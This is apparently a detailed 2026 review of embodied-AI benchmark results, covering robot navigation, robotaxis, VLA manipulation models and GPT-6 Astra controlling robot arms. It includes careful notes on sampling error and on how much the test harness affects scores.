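Specialised systems improved steadily but slowly. Their best odds of success rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2026, while the odds for systems without navigation training rose about 22-fold between 2024 and 2026. These ratios are approximate because most of the specialised systems were tested on the full set of 1,839 episodes, and most of the others on a sample of 100.

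GPT-6 Astra's lead is also less secure than it first appeared. Dai, Sun and colleagues put it at 9.2 points over the best trained system they knew of, but the lead over Robostral Navigate is only about four points, roughly the standard error of a score from 100 episodes. Robostral Navigate also took more direct routes, with an SPL of 74.2% against GPT-6 Astra's 71.5%. The evidence supports the claim that a general model has caught up with the specialists. That is still remarkable, because the best system of its kind scored 35% a year earlier.

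The way the model was connected to the simulator greatly affected its score. In the other study, by Dai, Wu and Zhu, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on 50 of the same 100 episodes. It was limited to 100 steps instead of 500, and outside software chose which earlier pictures and notes it received with each request. With the same medium reasoning effort but up to 500 steps and one continuous session, it scored 75.7% on all 100 episodes. Because both the step limit and the software changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

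The 52% success rate includes eight attempts, out of 26 successes, in which the robot merely happened to be within three metres of the goal when its steps ran out. Only 36% of attempts ended with a correct decision to stop. In one attempt, the robot finished 68 centimetres from the goal while the model was still issuing commands to move forward. In another, the model's output correctly stated that the robot still had to go through a doorway, but the robot kept turning on the spot.

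*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the highest scores. The model had notes it had made in training buildings. When the researchers allowed it up to 5,000 steps, its success rate rose from 80% to 88% on R2R and from 82% to 90% on RxR, with 100 episodes of each. However, they applied the larger budget only to episodes that had failed and kept all the earlier successes, so the failures effectively got a second try. Two of the eight extra successes on RxR came within the first 500 steps, as did five of the eight on R2R, so most of the R2R gain did not depend on taking more steps.

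Some of the remaining failures recur on every run. Dai and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra six times on each of the 100 R2R tasks, three times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. It succeeded every time on 62 tasks, failed every time on eight and had mixed results on 30. At the higher effort, it succeeded 95% of the time when the directions identified a place by its order, such as the second room, and 74% of the time when they used relations such as "behind" or "left of". This gap fits the weakness on relative direction in VSI-Bench, but the two groups contain only 14 and 13 tasks and may differ in other ways.

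### Several destinations in one instruction

LHPR-VLN tests longer journeys. One instruction names several objects, and the robot has to find them in the given order.

| | VLN-CE (R2R) | LHPR-VLN |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | 1 | 2 to 4 in the episodes used |
| Distance that counts as arrival | 3 metres | 1 metre |
| After the model stops | The episode ends | The next stage begins, even if the stop was wrong |
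| GPT-6 Astra, 500 steps | 80% | 21.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to 5,000 steps | 88% | 28.9% |

The robot has three camera views instead of one, but the 500 steps have to cover the whole journey. After each stop, the model is told which stage it is in but not whether it found the previous object. It can't go back to correct a wrong stop.

Much of the low score comes from having to find several objects in each journey. With the larger budget, GPT-6 Astra found 62.9% of the individual objects. If successes were independent, it would complete about 40% of two-object journeys, 25% of three-object journeys and 16% of four-object journeys. The actual completion rate of 28.9% is within that range. But the number of objects doesn't fully explain the low score, because an 88% success rate per object, the same as on R2R, would result in 68% of three-object journeys being completed. The one-metre limit and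 the need to search for objects probably account for some of the difference.

Recordings of the failures show other problems. In some, the model got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of its plan and wandered without getting any closer. Extra steps are little help once that happens. The higher step limit added nine completed journeys out of 114, and five of those finished within the original 500 steps. The published scores do not separate failures caused by lost plans from those caused by stopping at the wrong object.

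GPT-6 Astra's 28.9% may be too favourable, because the researchers kept only 114 of the 205 test episodes. They left out episodes whose target was not visible from the reference route, and such targets would presumably be harder to find. Claude Opus 5 scored 5.3% in the same comparison, and the best published specialist, FantasyVLN, scored 2.4%. GPT-6 Astra is therefore far ahead of earlier systems on long journeys. Its exact margin over FantasyVLN is unclear, because 2.4% matches five successes in 205 episodes, which suggests that FantasyVLN was tested on the full set.

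### Exploring other simulated places

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) tests a wider range of activities, with 760 tasks in eight simulated environments, including homes, city streets and abstract 3D games. The model sees one first-person picture at a time and replies with text commands such as "move", "rotate" and "pick". It has to look around for whatever it needs. A program then checks whether the final state of the environment meets the goal.

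GPT-5 did best of the 15 models, completing 17.4% of the tasks, and the best open model, Qwen-3.5, completed 14.1%. Human annotators completed every task in the simulator, so the low scores can't be due to impossible tasks. Poor motor control is also an unlikely cause, since the models can pick up an object with a single command.

Gao and colleagues also measured efficiency by dividing the length of the human solution by the number of steps the model took. The models that completed the most tasks were not always the most efficient. However, the efficiency score includes only successful attempts, so a model that completes only short, easy tasks can look efficient.

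SpatialWorld measures exploration less directly than LHPR-VLN because many of its tasks also involve handling objects or solving puzzles. Its results also do not include GPT-6 Astra, so its best score is out of date as a guide to the strongest models. On R2R, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice the 34% reached by a system built on GPT-5.

### On real robots

GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at navigating with a real wheeled robot. It succeeded in 9 of 23 trials across five tasks, such as passing a blue chair on the left and then approaching a wooden box. Sampling error alone makes any success rate from roughly 20% to 60% plausible. In some trials the model failed to keep track of its heading or of having already reached the goal area. In others it kept checking that it was on the correct side of the chair instead of moving on. It almost never recovered from a collision, and it never found the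 vacuum cleaner it was told to look for.

The equipment made the task harder. The robot had one uncalibrated camera, no map and no collision detection. It estimated its position from the speeds it was commanded to drive at, not from measured movement, so any wheel slip would make the estimate worse. A better-equipped robot, with several cameras and a laser scanner, found a washing machine and pressed the requested button in both trials, which took 41 and 52 minutes. A humanoid also succeeded in all three trials of turning, approaching a target and stopping. The tasks differed, so these results cannot show how much the better sensors helped, but the 9 successes in 23 trials depended on the robot as well as the model.

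### Why navigation is easier to put to work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, rated navigation the most mature. Its main explanation is that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but a gripper ten centimetres off will miss a glass. A moving robot also does not usually have to control the force of contact with an object, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably.

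VLN-CE's scoring is tolerant in the same way. A robot can stop almost three metres from the goal and still succeed, and it can correct its course many times along the way. LHPR-VLN is stricter, since it allows only one metre and makes a wrong stop permanent. Both benchmarks leave room for small position errors, but this doesn't help a robot that has lost track of its destination.

Deployed robots seldom face the problem these benchmarks pose. VLN-CE puts the model in an unfamiliar building without a map. According to Rivière and Denain, most robots that carry people or goods inside buildings work in fixed, mapped surroundings, and their ability to cope with new buildings is largely untested. The autonomous wheelchairs at Tokyo's Narita Airport may even follow set routes. Food-delivery robots serve small zones in a few cities, and the wheeled ones sometimes get stuck, occasionally in the middle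 of a road.

Reliability figures for these services are scarce. Because several organisations have used underwater inspection robots commercially for years, Rivière and Denain infer that the robots succeed well over 99% of the time. This commercial use is reasonable evidence that the robots are useful, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere, because customers choose the jobs.

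### Driverless taxis

Waymo's robotaxis have a far larger record of use than any robot in the benchmarks. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get past the patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle an unusual situation badly enough to be barred from a whole type of road.

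Neither the crash figures nor the suspension can be converted into a benchmark score. Waymo decides where its cars operate and maps those streets in advance, which removes much of the exploration that LHPR-VLN tests. The cars measure distance with laser scanners and radar, while GPT-6 Astra had to estimate distance from pictures in VLN-CE. In unclear situations, a car can stop and get advice from remote staff. This adds nothing to the crash count, but a robot that stopped halfway and waited for help in a benchmark would fail.

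The Tesla trend METR measured is based on how often a person takes over, so it is closer to a test of unaided driving than Waymo's crash record is. The crash record shows how safe the whole service is, including its maps and staff, but not how often the cars could finish a journey without help.

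## Robot manipulation with specialised models, up to August 2026

Handling objects leaves much less room for error than navigation. Until September 2026, the leading systems for manipulation were specialised robot models, mostly VLAs. In 2025, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but a policy built on π0.5 won a simulated housework contest with a success rate of only 12.4%.

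### How a VLA learns and acts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from PaliGemma, a language model that also understands pictures (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). PaliGemma has 3 billion parameters and learned from images and text on the internet. It can recognise a mug and interpret an instruction, but it cannot control a robot, so the developers added an "action expert", a network of 300 million parameters that produces movements.

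They then trained the combined model on public robot recordings and about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, which covered 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups, some with one arm and some with two. Each training example pairs the robot's inputs at one moment (two or three camera images, an instruction and its joint angles) with the 50 actions that followed.

The model learns these actions by removing noise, a method called flow matching. Write A for the recorded actions and ε for random numbers of the same shape. Training mixes them in proportion τ, between 0 and 1:

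A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture, pictures, instruction and joint angles, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To generate actions, the robot starts from fresh noise and updates it ten times, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right value is 0.6, a perfect network predicts 1.0 each time, so each update adds 0.1.

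Flow matching suits tasks with several correct solutions. If half of the demonstrators pick up a cup with the left hand and half with the right, a model that predicts the average movement would move both hands part of the way. With flow matching, the random starting point leads the model to one solution or the other.

Predicting actions in short sequences makes the motion smoother, and the large network doesn't have to run for every movement. At 50 actions a second, a sequence of 50 lasts one second. Robots usually carry out only part of a sequence before predicting a new one from fresh pictures. With the later model π0.7, robots carry out 15 or 25 of the 50 actions, which takes most of them 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

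For difficult tasks, the developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of carefully chosen demonstrations. The simplest tasks needed five hours of recordings and the most complex 100 hours or more. Black and colleagues argue that both the broad mixture and the polished demonstrations are necessary. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn to recover from its own, while a model trained only on the broad mixture works inefficiently.

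π0's broad training helped most when there were few demonstrations of the new task. With one hour of demonstrations of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did much better than earlier methods, but with five hours it did about as well as they did. Each result comes from only ten attempts.

The main alternative to VLAs starts from a video model, which predicts what the cameras will show as the task progresses, and derives the actions that would lead there. In theory, such a policy can learn how objects move from ordinary video, which contains no robot actions. Rivière and Denain say the company 1X uses this approach. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes a policy that predicts both video and actions and took second place in the 2026 housework contest.

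### LIBERO: near the ceiling since 2025

LIBERO's four suites vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves, the goal, and the length of the task. Researchers normally test a model 50 times on each of the ten tasks in a suite, as in *PAIR* (2026) and *ActionCache* (2026). *Beyond Which* (2026) collected the scores below, which are dated by conference, so some models are older than their dates suggest.

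| Conference year | Model | Average | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Octo | 75.1% | 51.1% |
| 2024 | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| 2025 | π0 | 94.2% | 85.2% |
| 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| 2025 | π0.5 | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| 2026 | X-VLA | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The best average on LIBERO rose by 20.6 points between 2024 and 2025, which multiplied the odds of success by about ten. It then rose by one point. With 2,000 attempts per model, chance alone often produces differences of half a point, so the benchmark can no longer reliably rank the leading systems. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reported 97.4% for its own model in October 2026, which is no better than the 2025 results.

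*LangForce* (January 2026) described the benchmark as largely saturated, with highly similar training and test scenes. A high score therefore shows that a policy can repeat familiar tasks with small variations. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) found that success rates can drop steeply when the camera moves.

### BEHAVIOR-1K: a low score on long tasks

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 household activities, chosen using surveys of what people would like robots to do. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used 50 of them, including cooking, cleaning and tidying, in detailed simulations of whole houses. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, totalling more than 1,200 hours. The robot has two arms and moves on a wheeled base.

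*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry and the conditions of the contest. The demonstrations averaged 6.6 minutes per task, and the longest tasks averaged 14 minutes. Each policy made ten attempts at every household task, with the robot and the relevant objects in new positions, and had twice as long to finish as people took on average when steering the simulated robot.

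The contest reported two scores. Full success requires the robot to meet every goal condition. The Q-score, which decided the ranking, gives credit for the fraction of conditions met. If the robot has to put three books on a shelf and a toy in a box but leaves one book on the floor, the attempt earns 0.75 towards the Q-score and 0 towards full success.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 teams, of which the organisers tested the top five on held-out attempts.

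| Team | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 0.159 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6% | 0.120 |
| Embodied Intelligence | 5.2% | 0.095 |

The winner completed 62 of 500 attempts. Based on the two scores, I calculate that its failed attempts met about 16% of their goal conditions on average, so most were not close to succeeding. Ten of the 18 teams had Q-scores of 0.014 or less on the public attempts, including four that scored zero.

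Embodied Intelligence competed in a separate track, where the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* allowed policies to get the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Its score was still low, which suggests that locating objects was not the only difficulty, though a stronger team might have made better use of the information.

### What went wrong in the simulated houses

The training data included all 50 tasks, so unfamiliarity with the tasks cannot explain these scores. Larchenko and colleagues replaced their model's language instructions with a number for each task.

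They labelled the causes of failure on 15 of the tasks. The most common, at about a third, was clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects. The robot also did steps in the wrong order, fell backwards while squatting, or kept trying to drive when something blocked its base. Some tasks it never completed included a very precise step that even the people steering the robot often failed.

The organisers' method of collecting demonstrations added to the problem. When an operator made a mistake, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the recordings showed almost no recoveries. A policy that closed its gripper on empty air was in a situation absent from its training data. Larchenko and colleagues added a simple rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in training. On 13 tasks with three attempts each, the rule raised the Q-score by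 a factor of 2.2.

Memory was another weakness. A robot holding a radio sees almost the same picture whether it has just picked the radio up or is about to put it back. The winning policy therefore divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and kept an estimate of which stage it was in.

Small errors also add up over a long task, as they do on journeys with several destinations. If a task has ten independent stages, a robot that succeeds at each stage 81% of the time completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 95% per stage, it would complete the task 60% of the time. A policy that completes most short tasks can therefore still fail at most long ones.

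### The 12% in the AI Index

Stanford HAI reports a 12% success rate for "real household tasks". This figure almost certainly comes from the BEHAVIOR contest, because the same chapter gives the winner's full success rate as its evidence on housework. People do want these tasks done, but no physical robot attempted them.

Scores on RLBench rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%. RLBench and BEHAVIOR are both simulations, and the clearest difference between them is that BEHAVIOR's tasks are longer. The difference in scores is therefore not evidence of how much performance drops when a robot leaves the laboratory, although Stanford HAI presents it as a gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes.

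### Opposite impressions of speed

Judged only by LIBERO, robot manipulation improved rapidly until 2025 and was then nearly solved, but judged only by BEHAVIOR, it had hardly begun. π0.5 was near the top of LIBERO in the same year that both leading BEHAVIOR entries used it as their base, so the difference comes much more from the tasks than from the robot models.

Neither benchmark gives a good measure of the speed of progress after 2025. LIBERO has almost no room for improvement, and the single BEHAVIOR contest shows performance at only one point in time. Later results on BEHAVIOR show improvement, but its size depends heavily on the starting point. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a rise in Q-score from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 2025 tasks over about a year, despite a time limit a quarter shorter. But *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's team had already reached 0.345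 on validation attempts by December 2025, and the improvement from that score is small.

Progress on Playground's index was also slowest in the year to August 2026. The BEHAVIOR Challenge expanded to 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations for its second contest, which opened in July 2026, so the new overall scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

### Real robots in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed physical robots by gathering evidence on particular tasks from companies, research papers and interviews. They used five levels of readiness:

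- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the required skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value.

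| Task | Level | Reported success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% | About 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower on simple items |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | About 52% on average across a set of tasks that included a key | About 5 times slower with a key |
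| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No complete attempt | Not measured |

Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. In interviews, roboticists gave a success rate of over 99% for warehouse robots in general, but this figure does not come from a published test. It also applies to a workplace that Amazon could arrange to suit the robot.

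How well robots fold laundry depends on the item. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. Its reported speed of about 60% of a person's is doubtful, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean a person needs a full minute. DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Mixed household laundry is harder, and no company had a robot folding the full range commercially.

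One task in the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges for household robots, was to use a key. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, guided only by cameras. The challenges' designer told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*) that he had expected the task to require a sense of force and had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. The result is an impressive demonstration of precision, but it is weaker evidence that robots can use keys in general. The robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training was specific to those two locks.

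The closest attempt at furniture assembly was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position for a shelf. It worked with one kind of plank, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Most of the demonstrations they reviewed used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting. A factory can keep its parts and lighting the same, but a purpose-built machine will usually outperform a learning robot there. A home robot has to handle new pans and rearranged furniture, because its owner will not want to retrain it after each change.

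Slowness is easier to tolerate. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, which amounts to nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed and two hours at a tenth. A household robot can also work while nobody is home.

The argument that transfer is the bottleneck rests partly on missing evidence. Most companies had not shown their robots working with new objects or in new places, which doesn't prove that the robots would fail there. Rivière and Denain sensibly refuse to assume transfer without a test, since companies have good reason to publish successful results. But transfer cannot be the whole problem, because robots failed the Olympic tasks about half the time even after task-specific training, and the BEHAVIOR policies failed at tasks they had practised. For tasks like these, robots first need to become reliable under familiar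 conditions.

Tidying and laundry were partial exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy rooms in other homes, where it often needed more than one try. A later model, π0.6, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

### New tasks and new robots in spring 2026

Physical Intelligence's main goal for its next model was transfer. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A fall from 90% to 70% triples the failure rate, but earlier robot models had rarely succeeded at new tasks.

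The model has about 5 billion parameters. During training, it receives an instruction along with information on how fast and how well the robot performed and whether it made a mistake. Developers can therefore train it on clumsy and failed attempts, then ask for a fast, top-quality attempt without mistakes when the robot is working. Some training examples also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. At run time, a separate image model can generate these pictures, an idea borrowed from policies based on video prediction.

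In the clearest test of transfer between robots, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Its laundry demonstrations came mostly from smaller, lighter robots, and none came from these arms. Operators of the smaller robots tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suited the larger arms better.

Ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots, tried the same task on the same unfamiliar arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7. With partial progress counted, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. These were the operators' first attempts at folding with these arms, so practice would probably have improved their scores. The comparison also doesn't cover folding by hand, which people do far more easily.

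The robot needed help with longer tasks that were new to it. A person talked it through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used the recorded instructions to train a second model to give such instructions automatically. Across five new tasks, the resulting system did about as well as it had with the human coach, and nobody had to steer the robot through the movements.

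It is uncertain how new these tasks were. The robot recordings contained no episodes of the air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other groups. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is too large for them to say definitively which tasks the model has seen. The results are good evidence that specialised models had begun to combine familiar skills in new ways, but Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself, and the success rates might not hold in an outside evaluation.

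General language models could do some of the human coach's planning, but controlling the arm was harder for them. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, language models that worked through a VLA handled objects far better than those that controlled the arm directly. The VLA did better still without a language model supervising it, though the best supervisors closed most of that gap. On tasks the VLA could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved its results.

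## General language models controlling robots, September to November 2026

Until September 2026, general language models were much better at planning a robot's work than at moving its arms. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1.13 out of 100 on RoboDojo when it controlled the arms directly, while GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 and beat all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. By October, other researchers had got GPT-6 Astra to complete about half of its attempts, mostly by changing the software around it.

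### Where the first lead came from

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks in five groups, and each group counts equally towards the overall score. Many tasks give partial credit, so scores are higher than success rates. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 22.5% of its attempts. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best specialised policy at the time.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 33.4 | 15.8 |
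| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Long-horizon | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| Open | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| Overall | 29.0 | 24.9 |

DM0.5 was ahead in three of the five groups, and scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on precision tasks such as inserting a key or plugging in a charger. GPT-6 Astra led overall only because of the open tasks, such as stacking blocks as instructed, for which RoboDojo provides no demonstrations. Without that group, DM0.5 would average 30.5 and GPT-6 Astra 27.6.

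### How the model controls an arm

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes the control loop. On RoboDojo, the model receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, along with the measured joint angles and gripper positions. It receives no depth measurements or object locations. It replies with a target position and orientation for each gripper, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. Each target can be at most 5 centimetres and about 20 degrees from the gripper's current position and orientation. Ordinary robot software works out how the joints have to turn and moves the arm. The model then receives new pictures and chooses the next target.

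This loop lets the model correct its mistakes. If the gripper closes beside a mug, the next pictures show the mug still on the table, and the model can open the gripper and try again.

Before most of the tests, the model also studied demonstrations of the task, usually ten for each RoboDojo task, and wrote notes for itself. The researchers didn't tell it what to record. Its notes typically contained instructions, example movements with their coordinates, reference pictures, small programs, and ways to check each step and recover from errors. The researchers then froze the notes and started a new session with them for every attempt, so nothing carried over from one attempt to the next. Using notes this way is a form of in-context learning.

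Specialised policies are trained on the same demonstrations, so the notes give GPT-6 Astra no unfair advantage. The model also adapts what it has noted. In a two-handed box-loading task, it adjusted the movements for a work surface 4 to 5 centimetres higher or lower than in the demonstrations.

The study's website belongs to SenseNova, the AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. SenseTime builds models that compete with GPT-6 Astra, so it would gain little by exaggerating that model's scores. However, the project's researchers also entered their own GPT-6 Astra agent on the RoboDojo leaderboard, so they have an interest in showing that additions like the notes matter.

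### Scores at the standard step budget

The study covers nine benchmarks, not counting navigation. GPT-6 Astra had notes on all of them except RoboLab, which provides no training data. The scores below are from runs with the normal step limits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best specialised system | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered versions of LIBERO tasks | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Long++ | Several steps in cluttered scenes | 82.0% | 97.5% |
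| SIMPLE | Walking and handling objects with a humanoid | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Chains of up to 16 steps | 44.0% | 82.2% |
| DexJoCo | Tool use and assembly with robot hands | 40.3% | 78.2% |
| RoboLab | Tabletop tasks in varied scenes | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed tasks | 29.6% | 54.2% (with π0.5) |
| BEHAVIOR | Long household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| Bench2Dex | Precise work with two robot hands | 25.5% | 25.6% |

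On four SIMPLE tasks, adding notes raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The notes helped most when the test tasks closely resembled the demonstrations, as in SIMPLE and the LIBERO benchmarks.

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. On the two LIBERO benchmarks with long tasks, the harness supplied the objects' positions, but it did not do so on RoboDojo. On LIBERO-PRO, another group's GPT-6 Astra agent had already reached 92.6%, so most of the gain over the specialised systems came from the model and not from this study's notes. On BEHAVIOR, the model achieved two and a half times the best specialised score but still failed in nearly two thirds of its attempts.

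### What π0.5 and the notes add

On RoboDojo, the researchers compared several ways of dividing work between GPT-6 Astra and a version of π0.5 they had fine-tuned for the benchmark.

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's proposals one at a time | 23.61% | 7.7 |
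| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's proposals four at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, with notes | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes, reviewing proposals two at a time | 54.17% | 19.3 |

When GPT-6 Astra only set subgoals, the robot did no better than with π0.5 alone. It did much better when GPT-6 Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. Reviewing four movements at a time used about a third of the tokens needed to review each one separately, and the robot succeeded slightly more often.

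The notes alone raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and π0.5's proposals alone raised it by 10.3. Together they raised it by 38.6, more than the sum of the separate gains. Perhaps the model needs to know what a correct movement looks like before it can judge π0.5's suggestions, but the experiment doesn't test this. A similar agent the project entered on the RoboDojo leaderboard has a success rate of 49.17%.

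The form of the commands also affected the success rate. GPT-6 Astra alone, without notes, succeeded 15.56% of the time when it specified gripper positions, 18.06% with directional commands, which give a direction and a distance, and 9.72% with joint angles. Joint angles are probably harder because the model has to work out how several rotations combine to position the gripper.

Sending four gripper positions at once lowered the success rate to 11.39%. Letting the model choose between one and four raised it to 20.00% and used less than half as many tokens as sending one at a time. The model could presumably take short steps where precision mattered and longer ones elsewhere.

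### How much depends on the harness

GPT-6 Astra alone scored 15.56% in this study but 22.5% in the first RoboDojo tests, so the same model's score can change noticeably with the software around it. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined this by changing the harness from the first tests in stages. They used 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks.

| Change, added in this order | RoboDojo score |
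|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 |
| Keep all earlier pictures from the attempt | 34.7 |
| Stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds and send new pictures | 38.0 |
| Report the fingers' actual positions and forces | 39.8 |
| Add distances estimated from the pictures | 42.4 |
| Let the model calculate positions with code, and remove the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 |

The first two changes nearly doubled the score on precision tasks, from 12.7 to 25.0, about the same as DM0.5. Part of GPT-6 Astra's low original score was therefore due to the harness. The planning software occasionally produced a wild movement, and in the original version the model received no observations until the movement was over.

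The estimated distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they were usually right about which objects were nearer. With them, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times in a set of 42 attempts, down from 41. The last change gave the largest gain, but it combined two things, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code. It also raised the cost to $12.53 per attempt, compared with $3.76 after the first change.

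*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) also found large effects on individual tasks. With the paper's harness, GPT-6 Astra stacked blocks as instructed in 100% of attempts, compared with 40% in the first tests.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, commands relative to the gripper's current position lowered the score from 38.0 to 33.9, so the small advantage of directional commands in the other study may depend on the rest of the harness. Demonstrations had no clear effect. Giving the model pictures from one expert demonstration changed its score from 38.0 to 39.9, and giving it a written record of the movements lowered the score to 35.2.

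The results probably conflict partly because the demonstrations came in different forms. In the larger study, GPT-6 Astra had ten demonstrations for most tasks and turned them into programs and checks, while Wang and colleagues inserted a single example into the conversation. A demonstration can also correct one mistake without changing the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' task with mahjong tiles, it taught the model to pass a tile from one arm to the other, which the model never did otherwise, but the model then knocked over the row of tiles and scored zero.

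*EBench*, a simulated benchmark with 26 tasks for a two-armed mobile robot, separately tests combining a language model with a specialised policy. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a description of one demonstration per task, while the specialised policies had trained on 6,600 demonstrations in total.

| Specialised policy | Policy alone | With GPT-6 Astra |
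|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 56.0% |

GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded 46.7% of the time, so each combination did better than either of its components. The combinations also used less than half as many tokens per success as the language model alone. In this set-up, GPT-6 Astra handed control to the policy for a chosen number of steps, without checking each movement. The same kind of delegation had failed on RoboDojo, but π0.5 was much weaker there, and delegation is useful only if the policy can carry out the movements.

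The combination also introduced a new kind of error. When the language model took back control while the robot was holding something, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, and the robot dropped the object. Yao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra on its own completed 73.2% of short tasks, 27.3% of long ones and 11.3% of those that required high precision and contact.

### On real robots

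In the physical trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra received no demonstrations. People wrote instructions covering details of each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes where to grip an object. Most trials had a limit of 60 minutes, and a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The model picked up and placed rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one single-armed robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots. It may sometimes succeed at inserting a plug, since a system with a true success rate of 24% would fail 11 times in a row about one time in 20. But the difference between its results with plugs and with rigid objects is far too large to be due to chance.

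The model also found a way to get a better view when putting a flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, and the camera on its wrist didn't show the vase's opening. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's wrist camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Demonstrations rarely contain such movements, because the people steering the robot can usually see the scene themselves.

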